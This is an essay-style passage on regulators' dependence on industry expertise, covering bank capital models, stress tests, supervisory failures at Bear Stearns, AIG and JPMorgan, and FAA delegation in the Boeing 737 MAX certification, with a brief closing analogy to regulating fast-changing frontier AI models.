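The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days, instead of VaR. The requirement now depends on how large the losses in that tail are. Supervisors still backtest by counting VaR exceptions, but for each trading desk as well as for the whole bank. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level must use the standard formula instead of its model.

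The standard adds a test of whether the risk model properly describes the desk's positions. Every day the bank calculates the profit or loss on the positions held the night before, once with the risk model and once with the systems it uses to value its trades. The risk model may leave out some things that affect prices, such as small differences between interest rates. If the two figures often diverge, the model is missing something, and the desk may lose permission to use it.

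The new test makes better use of the evidence because it draws on all 250 days, whereas a year's backtest depends on two or three exceptions. It can therefore expose a poor model even in a calm year. However, the bank supplies both figures being compared, so a mistake in how it values a contract could affect them equally. The comparison also provides little evidence about a crash that has not happened yet.

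The floor requires less judgement. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank using its own models must have at least 72.5 per cent of the capital that the standard formulas would require, counting loans and trading together. If the formulas give €100 million and the models give €60 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. A supervisor can enforce the floor without finding out why the models' figure is lower.

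The floor applies whether or not a bank is honest, so a bank with unusually safe assets might have to hold more capital than it needs. Once the floor sets its capital requirement, the bank also gains nothing by choosing safer assets unless the floor's formula counts them as safer. Supervisors have to choose the formulas carefully too. In the 2013 exercise, the committee found that an existing floor for some complex credit derivatives varied between banks even more than the models' results did, because the banks had calculated the floor from their own estimates of default.

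### The Federal Reserve builds its own models

Since the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has taken a more ambitious approach, using models its staff built. Each year it invents a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose, based on detailed data that the banks must supply. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed adds a sudden market shock and the failure of a major trading partner. The results help determine how much extra capital each bank needs.

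Unlike banks, the Fed does not save money when its models produce low loss estimates, so it lacks that motive for bias. It can also compare many banks' loans and apply the same assumptions to all of them. Developing this ability took years of hiring and data collection. To estimate losses on derivatives, the Fed still relies on banks' reports of how much their positions would gain or lose when prices move.

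A single set of official models also exposes every bank to the same errors. In *Math Gone Mad*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Dowd argues that the Fed's tests could cause the kind of crisis they are meant to prevent. If banks all buy whatever the Fed's models treat as safe, they will lose money together when the models turn out to be wrong. Recessions as severe as the Fed's scenarios are rare, so the Fed has few chances to check its models against one.

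For years the Fed published only general descriptions of its stress-test models, partly to stop banks from tailoring their portfolios to the test. Banks complained that they could not tell why their capital requirements rose or fell from year to year. In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued, arguing that the law required the Fed to let the public comment on the models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to allow public comment and published detailed documentation. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against the plan, warning that it would make the tests easier to game.

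Outsiders had little reason to trust models they could not see, and publication lets economists find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed. But publishing a bank test carries a risk that publishing a cipher does not, because a bank that knows the Fed's formula can buy assets whose losses the formula underestimates. The Fed could reduce this risk by updating its published models often and keeping each year's scenario secret until banks have reported their holdings. The October proposal would instead publish the scenarios for comment too.

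### Which rules apply in late 2026

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still included the desk-level tests in August 2026, but they bind banks only where national authorities have adopted them, as Canada, Japan and Switzerland have. The European Union postponed its new trading rules twice, most recently to January 2027. Britain also chose 2027 for most of its package, but delayed the part on internal models for trading until 2028. American regulators proposed their version in 2023 and began redrafting it after banks objected. Many of the world's largest trading banks are therefore still subject to the zones and multipliers of 1996.

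Regulators have made more progress on the floor. The European Union began applying it in 2025 at 50 per cent of the standard requirement, raised it to 55 per cent in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. In the United States, large banks that use models must also meet the full requirement under the standard rules, so using models cannot reduce their requirement below that level.

In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. The results of its 2026 stress test therefore did not change how much capital any bank needed.

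## Supervisors inside derivatives firms

The Federal Reserve's stress tests use data that banks submit. Supervisors can also go into a firm, read its internal documents and question its traders and risk managers. Some agencies keep resident examiners, who work full-time in a bank's offices. Such access might make up for weaker expertise, since an examiner who could not build a pricing model can still find out that nobody has checked it. American experience before and after the 2008 crisis suggests that access helps less than one might hope, partly because examiners who saw a problem often did little about it.

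### The 1998 dispute

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the exchanges where people trade standard derivatives. Banks also write private contracts, mostly swaps, in which one side might pay a fixed rate of interest and the other a variable one. In 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps between large institutions from its rules. By mid-1997 dealers had interest-rate and currency contracts outstanding with a notional value, the sum used to calculate payments, of $28.7 trillion. The contracts were worth perhaps 3 per cent of that, or about $860 billion.

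On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, then led by the lawyer Brooksley Born, asked the public whether the exemptions still made sense. The questions in its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) covered dealers' capital, internal controls and reporting. The agency wrote that it had no result in mind and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected the same day. A month later they asked Congress to temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

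In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born told senators that the market had outgrown the 1993 rules because less sophisticated customers had joined it and some contracts had become almost as standard as those on exchanges. Government auditors had counted 360 cases of customer losses, 58 per cent of which reportedly involved complaints about how dealers had sold the contracts. Born also quoted Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, as saying that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until a downturn tested it.

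Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, answered at the same hearing. He argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that some existing swaps might be illegal and unenforceable if swaps counted as futures. The law required futures to trade on an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them, and the CFTC could not exempt futures on certain securities. The CFTC's questions about how to regulate swaps had implied that they might be futures, and dealers were reportedly already moving business abroad. Summers added that most parties to these contracts were financial institutions "eminently capable of protecting themselves", and that anyone who wanted more regulation had to show the need for it.

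The legal worry was reasonable, but Congress could have removed it by declaring existing swaps enforceable and still let the CFTC collect information. Summers asked for evidence of a problem while opposing the CFTC's attempt to look for it. The Treasury wanted the President's Working Group, a committee of the four agencies' heads, to study the market instead. Born objected that the group had "no budget, no staff and little expertise in derivatives market regulation". The Treasury also assumed that everyone else would be safe if sophisticated firms could look after themselves, but AIG later showed that a sophisticated firm's mistake could threaten the whole financial system.

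That September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed arranged for its creditors to rescue it. After Born left in 1999, the Working Group still unanimously recommended excluding most swaps between large institutions from the CFTC's law. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, which also barred the SEC from regulating most swaps on securities, except to pursue fraud and similar abuses. Nobody can know whether the CFTC would have spotted the dangers of 2008, but after 2000 the job of spotting such dangers fell mainly to the supervisors of individual firms.

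### Bear Stearns

In 2005 the investment bank Bear Stearns joined a voluntary programme that let the SEC supervise the whole group. In return, the bank could use its own models to calculate its brokerage's capital, and it avoided restrictions that the European Union placed on foreign firms without a group-wide supervisor. The SEC had about 13 people monitoring the five firms it oversaw directly. They worked in teams of three, mainly through regular meetings with each firm's staff. In March 2008 lenders stopped financing Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan bought it with the Fed's support.

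The SEC's inspector general, with help from the finance professor Albert Kyle, then examined what the staff had known. The resulting report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that the staff had noticed many of the firm's weaknesses. They knew before Bear Stearns joined the SEC's supervision programme that its holdings of mortgage securities were growing and had at times exceeded the firm's own limits. They also knew that it had borrowed heavily. It had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3 per cent in their value would have wiped the shareholders out. The staff did not press the firm to reduce either risk.

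SEC staff had also learned that Bear Stearns had too few risk managers, and that they knew more about exotic derivatives than about mortgages, the firm's main business. The traders hedged with their own models, so the value at risk reported to the SEC measured a different risk from the one they thought they were taking. In 2006 the staff discussed problems at a subsidiary that, in Kyle's view, were precisely the kind that became the subprime mortgage crisis within a year. The staff did not get Bear Stearns to add a subprime market collapse to its tests.

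The staff did misunderstand one important danger. Their test of whether a firm could survive a panic assumed that the firm might lose its unsecured loans for a year but could always borrow against good collateral. In March 2008, lenders refused to lend even against good collateral. Bear Stearns had been working since late 2006 on a 60-day test that did not assume such loans would be available. Supervisors with access to the firm could have learned from its planners that their own test was too optimistic.

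The SEC division responsible called the report fundamentally flawed. It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and had relied on their informal notes. It said that Bear Stearns had responded to staff concerns about its mortgage models and had met international capital standards. The division compared those standards to an eight-foot levee, which its staff had raised to ten feet before a fifteen-foot storm surge. It still agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

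The agency's leaders disagreed about how much authority they had. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed the lack of a legal mandate and said that firms could leave the programme whenever they liked. The division replied that it had always believed it could require a firm to raise capital or shrink. Bear Stearns would also have lost its favourable capital treatment and faced trouble in Europe if it had left. More revealingly, the division wrote that its job was not to dictate the firm's business strategy. On mortgages and borrowing, then, the staff mostly understood the risks and chose not to press. The inspector general did not establish that pressing would have saved the firm, and hindsight makes it easier to pick out the warnings in old notes that proved correct.

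### AIG

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks, supervised the insurer AIG because AIG owned one. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2010), while AIG as a whole had about $1 trillion before the crisis. AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a bond or mortgage security defaults.

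AIG believed that the securities it had insured would almost never default. But many of its contracts also required it to hand over cash as collateral if the securities' market price fell or if a ratings agency downgraded AIG. Suppose AIG had insured $1 billion of securities and their price fell by 30 per cent. It might have to hand over up to $300 million at once, even if every borrower was still paying. In September 2008 these demands, along with losses in its separate securities-lending business, left AIG so short of cash that the Fed had to lend it up to $85 billion.

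Scott Polakoff, the office's acting director, admitted the following March that it had "focused too narrowly" on some parts of AIG, CBS News reported. He said it had relied too heavily on history and had not foreseen how risky the swaps would become. The supervisor in charge, C.K. Lee, had thought them "fairly benign products" because AIG told him so, according to Emptywheel's *Joe Baca* (2009), a blog post drawing on Matt Taibbi's reporting. According to the same post, government auditors had found only one insurance specialist on the office's staff.

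AIG is the clearest case of supervisors who did not understand what they saw. They needed enough interactional expertise to ask what would make AIG pay out and how much cash it would have when that happened, but they did not need to be able to price the swaps. One specialist on the whole staff was unlikely to provide enough of that expertise, and Lee appears to have accepted the judgement of the people whose work he was meant to question.

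By 2008, ignorance alone no longer explained the office's failure to act. According to Consumer Watchdog's account of a later hearing, the office raised concerns about AIG's derivatives that April and promised an in-depth investigation, but never carried it out. In its defence, the office told the trade publication Risk, in *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms*, that it had limited power over Financial Products because credit derivatives were unregulated, as Congress had decided in 2000. But it supervised the parent company, and Polakoff told senators that his office had counted as an acceptable regulator of AIG. In testimony quoted by LAist, he said it was time for the office to accept "some responsibility and accountability here".

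### The London Whale

JPMorgan's supervisors in 2012 had far more staff and clearer powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, had about 65 examiners on site. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London built up such large positions in credit derivatives that rivals called one of them the London Whale. Their portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

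The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the unit hid the risk from others and itself. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of that month it switched to a new model, which cut the reported figure from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

Part of the reduction was a mistake. JPMorgan's own review found that employees had to copy figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the calculated size of every movement. When the bank went back to the old model in May, its estimate of the unit's average value at risk in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

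Other warnings were still visible under the new model. Between January and April the unit broke its risk limits more than 330 times. By mid-April it had been over one limit for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings. Another of the bank's models had projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it went on to lose. A risk manager in the unit dismissed the result as garbage.

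The examiners had much of this information. According to *I Can't Keep This Going* in Mother Jones, the bank sent the OCC reports showing hundreds of breaches, but officials told the Senate they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether the new way of measuring risk should have been a red flag, and an official agreed that it should have. Examiners did not need advanced mathematics to ask why reported risk had halved while the portfolio was growing.

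The OCC clearly had the authority to ask the bank for information. Its examiners misunderstood where the danger was, but they were also slow to press. In 2010 they told the unit to document its investment policies and limits, then did not check that it had. The bank deserves some of the blame too. Managers pushed traders to understate losses by about $660 million, and Levin told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that the operation "hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public". Even on-site examiners depend on what the bank chooses to send, and 65 of them can receive far more reports than they can read closely.

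### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, to find out why the bank's supervisors had not done more before the crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that managers watered down findings through layers of review and that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) quotes his report as saying that many people thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks".

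Part of the cause was that examiners relied on good relations with bankers to get information, and often believed that "a non-confrontational style will enhance that process", according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Credit Union Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some staff blamed a lack of seniority and training. Weak expertise and a reluctance to press are therefore hard to separate. An examiner who is unsure of a point is more likely to give way when an experienced banker disputes it, especially if the examiner's managers may not offer support.

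One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark and he refused. Beim relied on interviews, which show what staff thought was wrong but not how often deference changed a decision.

The New York Fed responded by hiring more specialists. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance. The Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, refused to withdraw the finding and lost her job after seven months. She sued. According to ProPublica, a judge dismissed the case because the law she had relied on did not fit the facts, and did not rule on whether the Fed had retaliated.

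Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which journalists made public in September 2014. In one, officials discuss a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for it, which made Santander look better capitalised. A senior Fed official calls the deal "legal but shady". Officials planned to question Goldman about it, but after a mild meeting one of them worried that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Beim had described this same bargain, in which examiners go easy on a bank so that it will keep talking to them.

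The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "based entirely on performance grounds", in a statement quoted by PBS. Dudley told senators that supervision was stronger than ever. Segarra was in a dispute with her managers when she made some of the recordings, and the public heard only extracts. The extracts show how the officials talked about Goldman in what they thought was private, but they do not settle why Segarra lost her job.

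### What changed, and whether it helped

The SEC closed its voluntary programme the day after the inspector general's report, and the last two independent firms in it, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, came under the Fed's supervision. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and reversed much of the 2000 law. It gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over swaps and required dealers to report their trades. Many standard swaps now go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both every day. For most other swaps between large firms, regulators set minimum collateral. A seller like AIG would now have to put up cash from the start instead of facing sudden demands in a crisis.

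In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed after using swaps to bet on a few companies' shares through several banks. The banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. Each bank could see its own contracts with Archegos but not the firm's total, and dealers did not have to report this kind of swap to the SEC's new system until that November. A regulator with the combined data could have found the problem by adding up the positions.

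Supervisors remained reluctant to press firms even after gaining more information and authority. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had dropped most of the derivatives that would have protected it. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's supervision at the time, found that examiners had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the problems they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

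Supervision seems to reduce risk on average. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, compared the five largest banks in each Fed district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less volatile earnings and safer loans, and grew no more slowly. The researchers worked for a supervisor, but a study of savings banks by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche reached a similar conclusion. In 1983 a regional regulator moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left rather than move. With fewer examinations, the savings banks it oversaw took more risk and failed more often.

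Neither study shows that examiners have to work inside the bank. During President Trump's first term, officials dropped a plan to move some of them out of banks' buildings, so nobody has tested whether moving them out would make them tougher. In October 2025 the Fed said it would cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Its leaders want the remaining staff to concentrate on serious financial risks, which could help if the staff judge those risks correctly. In 2012 the OCC's examiners were also concentrating on the JPMorgan businesses they thought were riskier.

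## Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's engineers

The examiners who missed JPMorgan's losses worked in the bank's offices but were government employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on industry more openly, letting engineers employed by Boeing and other manufacturers decide on its behalf whether much of a new airliner meets its safety rules. Flying became very safe under this arrangement, but the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

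### Who signs for a new design

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets FAA regulations. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which regulations apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, by test, calculation or inspection. The company then does this work and writes up the results. Someone has to read each result, decide whether it satisfies the regulation and sign a statement saying so. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

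An FAA engineer can sign the statements about the design, but a designee often does. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes these designees as senior engineers, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, who work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer usually nominates them and pays most of their cost. The FAA makes the final choice, trains them and oversees their work. They keep working for their employer while they serve as designees, unlike officials on a temporary exchange.

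Congress first authorised the practice in the 1920s. The FAA is supposed to write the rules, design the tests and make the final decision while designees handle routine checks, but it has delegated more than those checks. In March 1980 there were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were 11. In some specialised branches there were more than 30.

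An internal FAA review in 1989 looked at the Boeing 747-400, whose flight management computer was very advanced for its time. The FAA branches that dealt with such systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of the test plans. FAA staff were "not sufficiently familiar with the system to provide meaningful inputs" to the tests. Branches that dealt with older technology, such as the aircraft's structure, delegated least, so the FAA was relying most on the manufacturer where the design was newest.

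### Firing birds into engines

Downer thinks the FAA could not have avoided this, and explains why using one of the agency's simpler tests. An engine has to cope with hitting birds, so testers run one at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. Engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, so the FAA wants each test to recreate the worst likely collision. That means deciding how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and at which part of the engine.

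Even the speed of the bird test is disputed. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at takeoff or landing, when most collisions happen. Critics wanted 250 knots, the maximum speed allowed at low altitude. The FAA answered that the spinning fan blades slice the bird, and that a blade takes the heaviest slice at the worst angle at 200 knots. An airline pilots' union doubted that anybody had proved this. The right speed also depends on the blade's design, since one blade might be most likely to crack at its leading edge, while another might twist and strike the blade behind it.

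No rulebook can settle such questions in advance for every engine. Engineers answer them with judgement, which they acquire by working closely with the engine for years. FAA staff don't work that closely with any one engine, and Downer argues that a bigger budget would not change this. So the FAA instead judges which engineers are competent and honest, and relies on their conclusions about the aircraft. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation.

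Overseeing certification requires interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the engineering with specialists, rather than contributory expertise, the ability to do it. Officials who talk throughout a project to designees, the manufacturer's engineers who act on the FAA's behalf, hear which teams are careful and which designs worry people. If respected engineers have serious doubts, Downer expects the FAA to find out.

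Downer argues convincingly that the FAA could never do without the manufacturers' knowledge, but less convincingly that it had to know as little as it did. In the 1980s and 1990s the FAA tried to build a group of in-house specialists and identified 23 subjects on which it needed them. By 1998 it had authorised 11 posts and filled eight. A later review of training records for 90 certification engineers found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported their work, though many had taken management courses. Downer sees this as a sign that the FAA's real job was to assess people. It could equally be a sign of neglect, and officials with outdated technical knowledge are also worse at judging which engineers to trust.

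### Do manufacturers want what passengers want?

Designees have an obvious conflict of interest. The usual defence, which the National Academy of Sciences made in 1980 and government auditors repeated in 2004, is that manufacturers need safe aircraft as much as passengers do. Crashes are public and can ruin a model's reputation. After several accidents involving the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, one airline ran full-page advertisements saying it owned none. Airlines cancelled options to buy the aircraft, and few bought its successor. Engineers also know their own families will fly on the aircraft they build.

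The incentive does protect passengers, but only from dangers that the company recognises. A manager who thinks a fault is harmless has no commercial reason to delay an aircraft over it, and delay is expensive. Downer also doubts that engineers are the most impartial judges of systems they helped to build.

### What decades of flying prove

The safety record seems to count against these doubts. In the late 1990s, the risk of dying in a crash was about one in 10 million per flight, so a person who took one random flight a day would have needed 19,000 years to face an even chance of dying in one. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 with identified causes, government auditors attributed only 12.5 per cent to the aircraft's design or systems.

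No test programme could have established such reliability beforehand. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight on average, and a single test system would take more than 114,000 years to run for that long. Engineers avoid this problem by using duplicate systems. If each of two systems has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million.

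It is hard to guarantee that the two systems fail independently. Suppose one in every hundred failures has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then about one in a million, a hundred times higher than first calculated. Birds are one such cause because they fly in flocks. In 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, forcing the pilot to land on the Hudson River.

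In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that the FAA's reliability predictions have usually been right because they rest mainly on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly. For example, they waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. Airlines also fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for years. If the last model rarely failed and the new one differs little from it, the new one will probably be about as reliable.

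The industry also investigates its failures thoroughly. In 1953 and 1954, two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight. Pressure tests had not revealed that metal could crack at the corners of the cabin's rectangular openings. Later airliners had rounded windows, but such a specific lesson is useful only when new designs resemble earlier ones.

This explains the safety record more convincingly than the virtue of designees does, though both could be true. It also limits what the record can prove, because safe flights in an old model are evidence mainly about the unchanged parts of a new model, rather than its new parts.

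### A new function in an old aircraft

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from it, and Boeing was in a hurry to sell it against a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

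The first version of MCAS was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, one from the angle sensor and one showing strong acceleration, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds as well, dropped the acceleration signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. From then on, one faulty angle sensor could set off a much stronger movement, and MCAS could repeat it after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

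On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, it activated four times in about six minutes.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault, so it did not class the system as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. Federal guidance is based on the assumption that pilots react within four seconds. In a simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew saved the same aircraft from the same fault only after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the stabiliser.

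### What reached the FAA

The FAA left approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS to Boeing's designees. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the stronger version of MCAS. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but important certification engineers and the group that decided how much training pilots needed did not. That group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

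Boeing had a financial reason to make the aircraft seem familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each MAX if pilots needed simulator training to fly it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two failures by designees. In 2013, a designee agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In 2016, a designee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, the faults behind both crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them properly, and the designee did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee also found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

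The second failure is more damaging to Downer's account, because second-order regulation is supposed to pick up this kind of doubt. One possible reason is that the FAA had changed the system since the years Downer's figures describe. It used to appoint designees individually. Under a scheme that began in 2005 and that Boeing joined in 2009, it authorised the company to choose and manage its own. That put Boeing's managers between the FAA and the people whose honesty it was meant to judge. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing designees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

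According to the committee, the FAA's managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49 per cent of respondents thought that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought that it delegated too much. The crashes may have influenced their answers.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached similar conclusions about delegation in 2021. It found that Boeing's arrangements did not make designees independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA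 had followed the established process, which means that the process itself allowed the flaw through.

An FAA engineer had to know that MCAS had become powerful enough for a sensor failure to matter in order to ask what would happen if the sensor failed, but did not have to be able to write flight-control software. The FAA was short of expertise in other areas, but here it mainly lacked information that Boeing employees had.

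The FAA was slow to act on the warning from the Lion Air crash. Its staff estimated after the crash that without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, but a second MAX crashed before Boeing had finished.

### Taking powers back and returning them

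The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the designees a company chooses, and must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating work on critical systems. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the law also allows larger fines for pressuring designees. Boeing had just agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations.

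The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing kept its wider authority to act for the FAA.

The pressure on designees continued. DOT OIG (2024) found that the FAA was taking longer to resolve allegations of undue pressure at Boeing, and that FAA managers had moved to expand Boeing's delegated powers without knowing about ongoing investigations. In 2025 the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to approve a MAX that the designee thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The designee had refused to sign, as the system intends. The fine for the alleged pressure and other violations was $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one airliner, and Boeing has since paid it, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1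 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

In September 2025 the FAA began returning Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks, which let the agency compare the two (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA said that production quality had looked similar whoever issued the certificates, and it restored Boeing's power to issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

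Alternating weeks is a better test than trusting the company, and it freed some inspectors to watch earlier stages of assembly. Still, the FAA published no figures with its decision, and Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs. Eight months is also a short time to look for rare faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. And the comparison covered finished aircraft, so it does not show whether a designee would now report a dangerous design.

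The FAA has kept more of the work on new designs. When it certified the MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilots' reactions and other new or critical features. It approved the longer MAX 10 in October. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this decision triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. These requirements include an extra check on the angle sensors under a 2022 law.

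Closer review requires more staff, and the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that the FAA did not have enough inspectors to complete all its required inspections or keep its institutional knowledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing aircraft to address new technology, a gap that let MCAS through certification. In November the office began another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

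### What a new technology lacks

Concorde had no close predecessor, and it flew too little to show whether it was as safe as ordinary airliners. It was supersonic, with an unusual wing, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude than other airliners. Only 14 entered service, and by Downer's count they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, since an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would still have a 5 per cent chance of crashing in its first 50,000. But even if Concorde had never crashed, 50,000 flights could only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. There are also too few nuclear reactors, in too many designs, to test the very low accident rates that experts predict.

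A regulator that delegates checks on a new technology has no long record of similar products to help it judge whether its designees' judgements are sound. It also has less chance to learn which engineers to trust, because few of them have made predictions that can be checked against what happened. Rapid change makes both problems worse. Companies replace frontier AI models within months, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so the old model's safe use is limited evidence that the new one is safe.

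Failures of a new product may also be harder to see than those of an aircraft. A crashed airliner leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and independent investigators publish what they find. The aviation industry's commercial reason to be careful depends on customers learning about such failures. If a new product causes harm that nobody notices or can trace to it, the regulator doesn't learn from the failure and the manufacturer doesn't lose sales.

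## Secondments, revolving doors and capture

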